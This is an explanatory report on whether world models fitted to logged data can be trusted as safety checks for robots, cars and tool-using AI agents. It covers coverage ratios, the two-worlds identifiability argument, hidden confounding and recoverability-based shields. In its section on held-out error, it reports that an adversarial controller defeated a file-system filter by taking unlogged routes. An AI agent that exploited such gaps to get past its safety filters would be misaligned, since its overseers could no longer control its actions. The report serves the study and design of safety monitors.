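# Can a World Model Fitted to Logged Data Be Trusted to Rule Out Unsafe Trajectories?

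## Logged transitions, fitted world models and safety checks

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. Given a description of the present situation and a proposed action, it predicts the next situation or gives a probability for each possible one. Engineers build such models for robots, cars and software agents, which can then try an action in simulation before taking it for real. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds, and in 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that a neural network had learned. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes how the term has since spread to video generators and much else. This report uses the narrow sense, which the survey traces to model-based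 reinforcement learning, in which a world model is a learned function from a state and an action to the next state.

A world model can also serve as a safety check. If it predicts that a plan ends in a collision or a deleted database, the system can reject the plan before carrying it out. Learning these predictions by trial and error would cause the accidents the check is meant to prevent, so engineers often fit the model to existing records, such as robot sessions, hours of driving and transcripts of software calls. All of the model's information about danger then comes from what other people or programs happened to do.

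### The log and the model fitted to it

The state s of the environment is everything about the present that affects what happens next, and a is an action. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. P is a property of the environment, and nobody knows it exactly. Often nobody observes s exactly either. For example, a robot has camera images, which an encoder compresses into an internal description called the latent, and the model predicts from that.

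The log is a fixed set of recorded transitions (s, a, s'), sometimes with a label marking the outcome as safe or unsafe. The behaviour policy is the rule, or the people, that chose the logged actions. The unsafe set contains the states that count as harmful. Even a very large log can contain few or none of these states. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a static training corpus.

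Fitting means choosing the model P̂ that makes the log most probable. This is maximum likelihood: pick P̂ to maximise the sum of log P̂(s'|s,a) over all recorded transitions. When states and actions form a short list, the answer is a table of proportions,

P̂(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a),

where N(s,a) counts how often the pair (s,a) occurs in the log and N(s,a,s') how often s' followed it. If an agent called a tool 1,000 times in some state and the call succeeded 880 times, the model puts the chance of success at 0.88. When states are continuous, engineers usually fit a function f that minimises the summed squared distance between f(s,a) and the recorded s'. Next-state regression of this kind is again maximum likelihood, provided that the noise around the prediction is Gaussian and equally wide everywhere.

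Every term in either sum comes from a recorded transition, so a pair that never occurs in the log contributes nothing, and the proportion above becomes 0/0. A neural network still extrapolates a prediction for such a pair, but the log contains no outcome to compare it with.

### From proposal to execution

Once the model exists, the guarded system repeats a short cycle:

1. A planner or policy proposes an action, or a plan of several actions.
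2. The model predicts the result: the next state, a longer rollout, or directly the chance of harm.
3. A check tests the prediction against the unsafe set, usually by comparing a risk score with a threshold.
4. If the proposal passes, the system executes it. If not, a backup policy such as braking takes over, or the proposer has to try again.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a small robotics case in which a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal, past a block whose position changes from episode to episode. The log holds 3,000 episodes of 60 actions each, chosen by a random behaviour policy. Each action is a run of five pushes. The researchers label an action as a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall, either while it is being pushed or while it brakes afterwards. Hazards make up 16.8%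 of the logged transitions. The planner searches for a promising plan inside the world model. A safety filter then computes a single risk score from each proposed action and a latent, which combines prediction and test in one step. If the score is above a threshold, the ball brakes. Without a filter, 37% of the episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the best of three filters, these figures fell to 6% and 1%, and the ball reached as many goals as before.

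*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a file-system sandbox for software agents. The state consists of four yes-or-no facts: whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write permission, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. The actions are the tool calls read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and HALT (which ends the episode and hands control to a human). The task is to write to the production directory after getting confirmation. The agent can cause harm in two ways: by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending. The log holds 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that does neither. The fitted model is a table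 of proportions, and the filter is a list of permitted calls for each state.

Guards for language-model agents often replace the table with a second language model that describes the likely consequences in words. *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate computers, works this way. Such a model gets part of its information from general text rather than from a log of the agent's environment. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write out the cycle for these systems as an algorithm. After a refusal, the agent revises its proposal and the guard checks the revision as a new candidate, until one passes or the budget for attempts runs out. On office-type digital tasks, this took about 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agent without prediction.

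### Held-out error, in-use error and trajectory risk

Papers tend to give one number for how good the model has to be for the cycle to work, but there are three such numbers, which a reader could easily confuse.

Held-out error is the model's average prediction error on logged transitions that the engineers kept back from fitting. It is an average over μ, the distribution of state–action pairs in the log. In-use error is the same average over a different distribution, ν, which consists of the pairs that arise when the new policy or planner chooses the actions. Trajectory risk is no prediction error at all. It is the probability, under the real P and with the check in place, that the system enters the unsafe set at some step up to a horizon T:

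risk = Pr(s_t is unsafe for some t ≤ T).

Held-out error is popular largely because it can be measured from the log alone. Measuring in-use error requires real outcomes of the actions the new policy prefers, which a fixed log may not contain.

A model's error rate can be much higher in use than on held-out data. Suppose one logged transition in 1,000 is a fast turn close to the block, and the model is wrong about every such turn but right about everything else. Its held-out error is 0.1%. If a planner chooses these turns for one step in five because they shorten the route, the error in use is 20%. If each mistake hides a collision and the mistakes occur independently, the chance that a ten-step plan contains at least one hidden collision is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

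The two error rates in the example differ by a factor of 200, which is the largest ratio of ν to μ over all pairs. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, squared error in use is at most the held-out squared error times this largest ratio. If the planner puts any weight on pairs outside the log's support, the ratio is infinite, and a model with zero error on the log can have arbitrarily large error in use. The paper's experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They trained latent world models for two simulated control tasks and let a planner use them. Across runs, held-out loss had a rank correlation of only 0.024 with task success, while a score for accuracy on states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. The experiments used only three training seeds per condition and measured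 task success, not safety. But anyone who infers safety from held-out error also assumes that low error under μ implies low error under ν, and that assumption failed here.

The drift also appears over time. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares a fixed world model with one that keeps learning as the agent's policy changes in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment. The fixed model's share of exactly correct predictions on the states its own agent visited fell from 81% to 68%, while the updated model's share stayed between 84% and 86%. Like the fixed model, a model fitted once to a log isn't updated as the policy changes.

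Some papers use accuracy on held-out data to justify relying on a model to judge risk. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026), on autonomous driving, reports an average position error of 0.34 metres over one second on held-out data and calls this sufficient for ranking a few candidate actions by risk. This modest claim may well be true over one second, but the paper supports it by noting that the held-out data share the state and action interface used in deployment. A shared interface means that the actions have the same format, but it is little evidence that the planner will propose actions similar to those in the data.

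In-use error is more relevant to safety. If the error at a pair is measured as the share of probability that the model places on the wrong next states, then the predicted risk and the real risk differ by at most T times the average in-use error, where T is the horizon. This bound guarantees a low real risk only if the predicted risk is low and the average error is still small after being multiplied by T. An error measured in metres gives no such bound, because a prediction that is only five centimetres off can put the ball on the wrong side of a wall.

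Correctly predicting the result of each single action is also not enough to rule out unsafe trajectories. Zhao and colleagues ran candidate actions in an isolated copy of the environment and gave the agent the observed result instead of a prediction. The agent, the language model Qwen3.5-27B, scored 84.7 out of 100 for staying within safety boundaries, compared with 85.1 when given ordinary predictions and 76.8 when given none. Violations still occurred later in the trajectories. This can happen in the file-system sandbox, where a change of permissions destroys nothing but makes a later harmful write possible.

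That sandbox also shows that a system can be unsafe even when its model fits the data well. Among the pairs with enough data to meet Baheri and Wei's quota, even the least-observed pair had 9,118 observations, enough to estimate a probability to within about half a percentage point. One of the filters they tested treated the fitted model as exact, certified zero risk and blocked nothing. An adversarial controller behind that filter then caused harm with probability one, on all 200 random seeds, by taking routes the scripted agent had never taken.

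Researchers have begun to distinguish these quantities. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate evidence about the model, planning, executed behaviour and sustained operation, and argue that none of these automatically implies another. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of robotics benchmarks, proposes reporting a separate number for the gap between a model's prediction quality and the success of the robot that uses it.

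### What it would mean to exclude unsafe trajectories

A trajectory is unsafe if it enters the unsafe set in the real world, whatever the model predicts. A check rules out unsafe trajectories in the strict sense if it rejects every proposal that would produce one, and in a weaker sense if it lets through at most a stated fraction of them. Both requirements concern the real dynamics P, but the check computes with the fitted model P̂, so any claim that it meets either one needs an assumption relating P̂ to P for the actions that will actually be proposed.

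A safety check can falsely accept an action or plan that is unsafe in reality, or falsely refuse one that is safe. Ordinary error measures treat overly pessimistic and overly optimistic predictions alike, but only the optimistic ones produce false acceptances. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot model fitted to a fixed dataset. In a situation unlike its data, the model predicts that the robot will jump out of the failure region into a safe state, so a filter that relies on this prediction accepts the action.

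Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either mistake when hazards are rare. A check that accepted everything in the maze log would be right 83.2% of the time but would miss every hazard. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in language models that predict risk on recorded trajectories. The models had respectable accuracy but missed many risky cases.

A filter can eliminate false acceptances by refusing everything. Baheri and Wei note that a filter that permits only HALT always satisfies their risk limit, and call it "safe and useless". Real systems can move towards this extreme. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions that the guard relied on, the safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the genuine predictions, but task completion fell to 13.7 out of 100. Readers can therefore learn very little from a safety score reported without a measure of false refusals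 or completed tasks.

A stricter threshold lets fewer hazards through but rejects more safe actions, and how many more depends on what the latent retains. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that about 2% of hazards would pass. The filter on the planner's own latent then rejected 30% of safe actions, while a filter with a separate encoder, trained on the safety labels, rejected 16%. With the threshold ten times stricter, these figures rose to 67% and 28%. The 2% is an average over all kinds of hazard. The planner's latent had lost the block's position, and its filter accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

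The "stated fraction" is a share of hazards, not of all trajectories. If 16.8% of proposals are hazards and 2% of those pass, about one proposal in 300 is an accepted hazard. With 60 independent proposals per episode, roughly one episode in six would contain an accepted hazard. The ball did better than this when the planner drove it, but the 2% holds only for hazards drawn in the same way as those used to set the threshold. Those came from the log's random actions, and a planner does not propose actions at random. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to the actions a planner proposes for future work.

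## What logs cannot show about actions never taken

Neither a better network nor a longer log can, on its own, make a model's predictions trustworthy for state–action pairs that never occur in the log. The proof takes a few lines.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose two worlds have the same states, actions and behaviour policy. Their transition probabilities agree for every state-action pair that the policy ever chooses but differ for one pair (s\*, a\*) that it never chooses. Taking a\* in s\* leads to a safe state in World 1 and into the unsafe set in World 2.

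The probability of recording a particular log is a product. It contains the chance of the first state and then, for each step, the chance that the behaviour policy picks the recorded action and the chance that the recorded next state follows. The pair (s\*, a\*) contributes no factor, and every other factor is the same in both worlds, so

Pr(log | World 1) = Pr(log | World 2).

Maximum likelihood therefore gives no reason to prefer either world. Bayesian updating doesn't help either, because someone who gave World 2 a probability of 1% before seeing the log should still give it 1% afterwards. A log a thousand times longer would make no difference if the behaviour policy still never took a\*.

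Engineers who run the same fitting procedure on the same log get the same model in both worlds. Its prediction for (s\*, a\*) comes from the network's architecture, its starting weights and the engineers' other assumptions. A check based on that model gives the same result in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them, because accepting a\* is wrong in World 2 and refusing it is wrong in World 1. Randomising the decision doesn't solve this, because a check that accepts a\* with probability p is wrong with probability p in World 2 and 1 − p in World 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

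The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful, and designers often choose to refuse any action the log doesn't support. This can be sensible, but it gives them no information about a\*. Refusing a\* can also be the more dangerous choice, as when a\* is a swerve that would avoid a pedestrian and the backup policy would brake too late to prevent the collision.

The argument depends on the behaviour policy being the same in both worlds. If operators avoid a\* because they know it is dangerous, its absence from the log is evidence of danger. But operators also leave out actions that are slow or that never occurred to them, so using this evidence requires an assumption about what they knew.

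### The Dual-Frontier theorem

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use the same kind of construction to study an agent that plans with a world model and earns less reward than it could have. They ask whether the record of the agent's behaviour is enough to determine how much of the loss is due to the model and how much to the planner. The planner's share is the loss that would remain if the planner had the true dynamics, and the model's share is the rest.

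In one example, an agent chooses one of three actions, each of which leads either to a good state with reward c or to a bad state with no reward. The planner compares only the first two actions and takes the first if they tie. The model predicts that every action leads to the bad state, so the planner takes the first action, which leads to the bad state as predicted. The third action would have led to the good state.

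The second action's real chance of success can be anything from 0 to 1. If it always succeeds, a correct model would have led the planner to take it, so the whole loss is due to the model. If it never succeeds, a correct model would have changed nothing, and the whole loss is due to the planner's narrow search. The agent's record is identical in every case, however many episodes it contains. Zhu and colleagues prove that any estimate of the planner's share therefore has an expected error of at least c/2 in some of these cases, and always answering c/2 does as well as any other method.

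The theorem is about diagnosing failures that lose reward, rather than preventing them. It applies to safety because the model in the example is exactly right about every action the agent took, and all the ambiguity is about an action it didn't take. If the bad state is unsafe, the same record is compatible with that action having any risk from 0 to 100%. The theorem also means that after an accident, engineers may be unable to tell from the record alone whether to repair the model or the planner.

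Zhu and colleagues tested this with 400 pairs of small simulated worlds. The two worlds in each pair shared a learned model and a passive record but differed in one unobserved action. From the record alone, attribution was correct 50.25% of the time, which is about chance. Adding enough trials of the missing action raised accuracy to 100% and reduced the average error in the estimated effect of the model from 0.0900 to 0.0189. The new trials accounted for all of this improvement. The theorem predicts the near-chance accuracy, so that result is more a check on the theory than a discovery.

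Their remedy is a rule for deciding when to replace a reference behaviour with one that the model recommends. Let S be the predicted gain, B a bound on the model's error in that comparison, and ξ a bound on the error from running only a limited number of simulations. The rule accepts the change only if

S − B − ξ > 0.

In the simulated worlds, the researchers compared this rule with accepting every change that had a positive predicted gain. Over 11,520 requests, the rule reduced the share of harmful changes, meaning those that lost return, from 5.10% to 0.30%.

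Everything then depends on B, which requires evidence about the kind of change the rule has to judge. For software agents that call tools, Zhu and colleagues set aside 20% of the requests and used the reference answers to measure how wrong the model's predicted gains were. On one function-calling benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 69.12% of tasks by itself, on 22.50% when it accepted every revision the world model proposed, and on 78.12% with the rule. Reference answers make it possible to score any proposed call, but a fixed robot log has no such answer for a movement that was never made.

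Even with this evidence, the guarantee covers all requests together, not the accepted ones alone. If the chance that a request is both harmful and accepted is at most 5%, and the rule accepts 10% of requests, up to half of the accepted changes could be harmful.

### What it costs to try every action

If the environment has a short list of states and actions, engineers can remove the ambiguity by trying every pair many times. Zhu and colleagues derive how many trials are enough. With D states, m state–action pairs and an allowed probability α that the audit's error bounds fail, it is sufficient to try each pair n times, where

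n > (2/s²)[D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)].

The quantity s is how much more error the transition probabilities could contain before the predicted gain might vanish. It equals the predicted gain minus the most that the model's actual errors could have contributed to it, all divided by K = R·H(H − 1), where R is the largest possible reward per step and H is the number of steps. K converts an error in the transition probabilities into the largest error it could cause in the comparison of two behaviours. Halving s quadruples the number of trials.

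With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 state-action pairs. For α = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the formula gives 200 × (11.09 + 8.54), or about 3,930 trials per pair and about 251,000 in all. This assumes a fairly clear-cut decision, since in a four-step task with a reward of at most 1 per step, s = 0.1 corresponds to a margin of 1.2 out of a maximum return of 4. In a twelve-step task, a margin of one tenth of the maximum return makes s about 0.009, and the formula gives about 475,000 trials per pair, or 30 million in all.

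These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, since the bound covers every pair and every later comparison. Settling a single doubtful action can take far fewer trials. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower limit for that case. If the reference action succeeds 50% of the time and the doubtful action either 55% or 45%, a test that is right with 95% probability in both cases needs at least 67 trials.

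Whether the number is 67 or 251,000, these are new trials in the real environment. Someone has to put the system into each state being tested and take the action, even if it may be harmful. A fixed log cannot include new trials, and nobody would allow such trials with cars or medical devices.

A more modest aim is to certify a model one transition at a time. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, do this for the model implicit in an agent's behaviour. Their algorithm gives the agent goals that depend on a single transition, such as producing it exactly r times in n attempts, and infers from the agent's choices what probability it assigns to that transition. If the agent's success rate on these goals stays within a small fraction δ of the best possible, the inferred probability has an error of order 1/n + δ. They also prove that any model constructed from the agent's behaviour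 must differ from the true dynamics outside the certified transitions. The method is useful for plans that use only certified transitions, but it needs the true transition probability as an input to check the agent against, and that probability is unknown for an action nobody has tried.

### Coverage as a ratio of frequencies

Most actions are neither completely absent from the log nor thoroughly tested. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from fixed logs, measure what lies between with the same kind of ratio that limits a model's in-use error. Let d(s,a) be the share of steps on which a new policy would be in state s and take action a, and let μ(s,a) be that pair's share of the log. The coverage coefficient of the policy is the largest value of

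d(s,a) / μ(s,a)

over all pairs. It is 1 if the policy visits pairs exactly as often as the log does. It is 50 if some pair makes up 10% of the policy's steps but only 0.2% of the log, and it is infinite if the policy ever uses a pair that the log lacks.

Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, distinguish coverage of one policy, which requires the ratio to be moderate only for that policy, from full coverage, which requires it to be moderate for every possible policy. For full coverage, the log must contain every state-action pair that any policy could reach. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that only a highly exploratory dataset can provide this. A log of competent operators contains little exploration but covers their own policy very well, so imitating them may be enough.

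Logged data that cover one good policy can be enough for learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the optimal policy's coefficient. If that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy.

Checking safety is harder than learning a policy because the check must evaluate whatever the planner proposes. A learning algorithm can search for one good policy and ignore everything the log doesn't support. If the planner can propose anything, the check needs either a log that covers every state-action pair or a rule for rejecting pairs the log doesn't support.

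Engineers can't directly calculate the ratio to check whether it is small enough. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual coefficient depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows, so engineers can only estimate it. Using a known planner instead of the optimal policy removes only part of the difficulty, because how often that planner would visit each state depends on the real dynamics, including the results of actions that the log doesn't contain.

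Some definitions also give little weight to rare events. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a "clipped" ratio, which requires very little data for state-action pairs that the optimal policy rarely visits. This is reasonable for average reward, because a pair that comes up once in a million steps can't change the average much. But if a system may cause at most one serious accident in ten million trips, one such pair could be enough to reach that limit.

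### Joining pieces of different trajectories

Covering the individual state–action pairs in a plan takes far less data than covering the whole plan. Suppose an inspection robot passes five stations in a fixed order and chooses one of ten settings at each. The behaviour policy picks settings at random, so each of the five actions in a proposed plan occurs 10% of the time at its station, and the whole sequence has probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. A log of 10,000 runs probably doesn't contain the sequence, but it contains each of the five station–setting pairs about 1,000 times.

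A world model can use these separate observations because it estimates the result of each setting from all the runs that used it, whatever they did at the other stations, and then combines the five predictions. The largest ratio is 10 for pairs, compared with 100,000 for whole sequences. This is an advantage of fitting a model over looking for past runs that match the proposed plan.

Joining the pieces is valid only if the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Suppose the highest setting heats the robot's motor and the log has no temperature reading. One or two high settings in a row do no damage, but five burn out the motor. Nearly every high setting in the log came after gentler ones and ended well, so the model predicts that five in a row will end well too. The log supports every state-action pair in the plan, but the true state includes the temperature,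 and the log contains almost no data on a hot motor.

### What can justify extrapolation

Engineers usually think they know something about an action missing from the log, and they are often right. If they have measured a car's stopping distance at 40 and 42 km/h, they don't need a new experiment for 41. But they are relying on an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds, and the question is how they know that assumption is true.

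Predicting what happens at 41 km/h requires assuming smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar results. If a car's clearance from a wall changes by at most 0.1 metres for each km/h, and the log shows a clearance of 1.2 metres at 40 km/h, the clearance at 45 km/h is at least 0.7 metres. At 52 km/h the guaranteed clearance falls to zero. The log would refute the figure of 0.1 if two recorded speeds 1 km/h apart had clearances that differed by 0.3 metres, but it can't confirm the figure, because the tyres may lose grip at some speed that nobody recorded. Smoothness is most doubtful for collisions and skids, because they are abrupt changes, and these are the events a safety check most needs to predict.

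A known physical formula can extend predictions to actions that were never logged. If braking force is constant, stopping distance is proportional to the square of speed, so a car that stops in 5 metres from 30 km/h needs 20 metres from 60 km/h. Only one constant has to be estimated from the log. If the brakes weaken as they heat up, the formula is wrong at 60 km/h even though it fits every recorded stop. But people can write down the conditions under which such a formula holds and check them separately. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between physics simulators, which may have explicit assumptions about when they are valid, and learned simulators, which depend on assumptions about their data and how they generalise.

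Sometimes engineers know which outcomes are possible without knowing how likely they are. The file-system sandbox, for example, has only 16 possible states. If none of an untried call's possible outcomes is harmful, a check can accept the call without estimating their probabilities. This knowledge has to come from the software's design, because a call that has produced only two results in 10,000 logged runs may have a third that occurs only under conditions the log doesn't contain.

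### Where predictions fail in practice

The two-world argument shows only that a model may be wrong about unsupported pairs, so a network could still generalise well in the environments people care about. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, measured where such predictions go wrong. They trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and kept 10 other tasks for testing. They use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what the simulator would do.

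Researchers found three kinds of error in learned world models. The encoder can misrepresent the present scene, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. The model can predict almost the same future whatever action it receives, so it can't be used to compare a safe action with an unsafe one. A long rollout can also contain impossible events, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point. On the four tasks the researchers mapped, errors were concentrated at the edges of the region the data covered. Three scores computed from the model itself had rank correlations of about 0.80 in magnitude with rollout error on about 9,000 held-out sequences.

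On the 10 new tasks, predictions were very poor. The model's reconstruction of a single image had a squared error roughly 100 times as large as on familiar tasks, and its rollouts were much less accurate than simply repeating the last frame. Hansen and Wang then continued training with 50 recorded trajectories per task and varied who had chosen the actions. This comes close to a direct test of what a log's actions contribute:

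| Source of the new trajectories | Image reconstruction (dB, higher is better) | Task score when planning with the model (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| An agent that does nothing | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 37.9 | 0.390 |

The model learned what the new tasks look like from trajectories in which the agent did nothing, and its images became almost as accurate as with expert data. But planning with the model became worse than with no new data, scoring only slightly above the 0.118 that random actions achieve without a model. Image accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem.

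Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage. The results support this for their setting, though the task scores come from only three episodes per task and measure reward, not safety. Giving every existing task equal weight in training improved rollouts by only 0.88 dB, which suggests that rebalancing a log can't replace missing data. They say it is still unknown whether the findings apply to models with billions of parameters or to real robots.

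Driving logs contain many dangerous moments, but nearly all of them end safely because the driver brakes or swerves in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests what models learn from such data, using 100 real accidents filmed from inside a car that was involved. The researchers gave two driving models, Vista and GEM, a frame from between 2.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact, along with the path the car actually took. The models often generated a future without a collision, so a safety check that relied on such a model could accept the path that caused the crash.

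To fix this, the researchers trained a model on accident videos as well as routine driving. They report that it predicts imminent collisions more faithfully and seldom invents them in routine driving. This is evidence that the missing outcomes were the problem, but the fix adds new data rather than getting more out of the old log. About 40% of the training clips showed a crash before rebalancing, so the model can learn what collisions look like but not how often they occur on the road.

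### Causes the log does not record

Drivers and operators react to things that a log doesn't record, so the log can be misleading even about actions it contains thousands of times.

Suppose that operators restart a machine only when an alarm is off, and that the log doesn't record the alarm. The alarm is on 20% of the time, and restarting always causes harm when it is on and never when it is off. In 10,000 recorded occasions, the operators restart about 8,000 times and wait about 2,000 times, all without harm. A model fitted to this log estimates the risk of restarting as zero, but a planner that restarts at times unrelated to the alarm causes harm in about 20% of its restarts.

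The two figures answer different questions. In the log, a restart is a sign that the alarm was off:

Pr(harm | restart) = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

The first term is for the alarm on and the second for the alarm off, each multiplied by its frequency among the recorded restarts. When a planner restarts without regard to the alarm, the alarm has its ordinary frequencies instead:

Pr(harm | do(restart)) = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2.

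The notation "do" marks an action imposed from outside rather than one observed in the data. Hidden confounding occurs when an unrecorded cause influences both the choice of action and its result.

None of the coverage measures detects this problem. Restarting is the most common action in the log, and a policy that always restarts has a coverage ratio of only 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the 8,000 harmless restarts were a random sample, they would put the risk below 0.04% with 95% confidence. Held-out error is zero because the held-out restarts come from the same operators.

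*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) states that predicting from a logged action is the same as predicting the effect of imposing it only when the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history. A driver who brakes because of something the camera missed violates this condition.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a model can satisfy it and still not answer an accident investigator's question. Suppose a car comes out of a side street just after the prediction starts, and the investigator wants to know what would have happened if the recorded vehicle had accelerated. Each real episode has only one recorded action, so they used a simulator to rerun the same events with a different one. Given only the earlier history and the new action, the driving models often failed to reproduce what happened in that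 episode. In one example, the emerging car was missing. Giving the models the recorded footage of what followed recovered much of the missing detail, but not what stayed hidden from the camera behind obstacles.

With hidden confounding, a log may still put bounds on the risk without determining it exactly. In the machine example, the operators restarted harmlessly on 80% of occasions, and the log doesn't show what restarting would have done on the other 20%, so the risk of always restarting is between 0 and 20%. In general, the upper limit is the share of occasions on which the operators took the action and it did harm, plus the share on which they did something else. For an action they chose only 10% of the time, the upper limit is at least 90%, which is rarely useful.

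Adding the alarm to the recorded state reveals that the log contains no restarts with the alarm on, so a check that rejects unsupported state-action pairs will reject those restarts. But the original log contains no sign that an alarm is missing from it, so somebody has to find out how the operators made their decisions.

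## One-step admission rules and what passing one guarantees

Even if a log has none of these gaps and the model fitted to it predicts every next state correctly, a one-step check that uses the model can still let a car crash. This is because an action can lead to a state where harm has not yet occurred but can no longer be avoided.

Many checks judge one action at a time. A one-step admission rule accepts or refuses an action from the predicted result of that action alone. In one common form, the model predicts the next latent, f(z,a), and a classifier ℓ turns it into a safety margin, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The rule accepts the action if

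ℓ(f(z,a)) > 0.

Other rules score the latent and action directly, without using the predicted state. A function s(z,a), fitted to logged transitions and their safety labels, gives each latent and action a risk score, and the rule accepts the action if the score is below a threshold τ. The filters for the ball in the maze work this way. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also uses a version for robots whose policies produce actions in short runs. The model predicts each latent in the run, and the rule accepts the whole run if the highest predicted probability of failure is below a threshold.

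The safety label determines what accepting an action guarantees. A label can record whether harm has occurred by the end of the action, or whether harm is still avoidable at that point.

### When the next state is safe but the crash is unavoidable

A car with speed v and braking deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 5 m/s². If the car is 8 metres from a wall that it can't steer around and keeps its speed for another tenth of a second, it will be 7 metres from the wall and won't have hit it, so a rule that classifies the next state accepts the action. But even if the car brakes immediately at 8 metres instead, it will hit the wall at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 8), or about 4.5 m/s.

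The rule keeps accepting steps until the car is 1 metre from the wall, when one more step would end in contact. Braking then lowers the impact speed only to about 9.5 m/s. The crash became unavoidable when the car drove on from 10.5 metres, where it could still have stopped, to 9.5 metres. Every prediction was correct. Checking more often makes things slightly worse, because with steps of a hundredth of a second the rule doesn't refuse until the car is 10 centimetres from the wall.

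*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) describes the same problem for a four-legged robot, whose commands can respect every current distance limit and still leave too little room to stop. Its filter simulates a stop and checks the robot's distance from up to 120 obstacle points at 20 moments during the stop.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a small example for robot policies. Two actions have the same immediate reward and cost, and the policy gives them equal probability. In one world only the first action can lead to safe completion of the task, and in another, equally probable world only the second can. A rule that uses only these quantities must choose the same way in both worlds, so on average it succeeds half the time. A rule that checks whether a safe continuation exists succeeds in both.

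### Recoverable states and the proof by induction

A filter can fix this by checking that the system can still reach safety after the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) builds this check from a backup policy and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves under the backup policy. For a car whose backup policy is to brake, the invariant set contains the states where it has stopped clear of the wall. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system from there to the invariant set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. The filter accepts an action only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

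A car with speed v at distance d from the wall is recoverable if d > v²/10. At 11.5 metres and 10 m/s, the filter lets the car drive on to 10.5 metres. The filter then rejects the next step, which would end at 9.5 metres, so the car brakes and stops half a metre from the wall.

The system never enters an unsafe state if the dynamics are exact, the backup policy is valid and the system starts in a recoverable state. Bastani proves this by induction, with the hypothesis that the state at time t is recoverable.

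- If the filter accepts the proposed action, the next state is recoverable, because that is the condition for accepting it.
- If the filter refuses, the backup policy acts. Its path from the present state is safe and ends in the invariant set, so the same is true of the path that remains after one step. If the system is already in the invariant set, it stays there. The next state is therefore recoverable in this case too.

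Every later state is then recoverable, and therefore safe. The proof needs no assumption about the planner, so the guarantee holds even for a planner designed to cause a crash.

Bastani tested the filter on a simulated cart that has to move without letting an upright pole fall. He trained a policy on runs of 200 steps and then ran it for 1,000. The policy moved the cart well, but its safety rate fell to essentially zero, compared with 100% when the filter was used. In runs of the original length, the unfiltered policy was perfectly safe, and the filter only reduced the distance the cart covered.

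The proof uses the dynamics twice, to predict the result of the proposed action and to simulate the backup policy from there. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The filter still lets the car drive to 10.5 metres from the wall, but stopping takes 12.5 metres, so the car hits the wall at 4 m/s.

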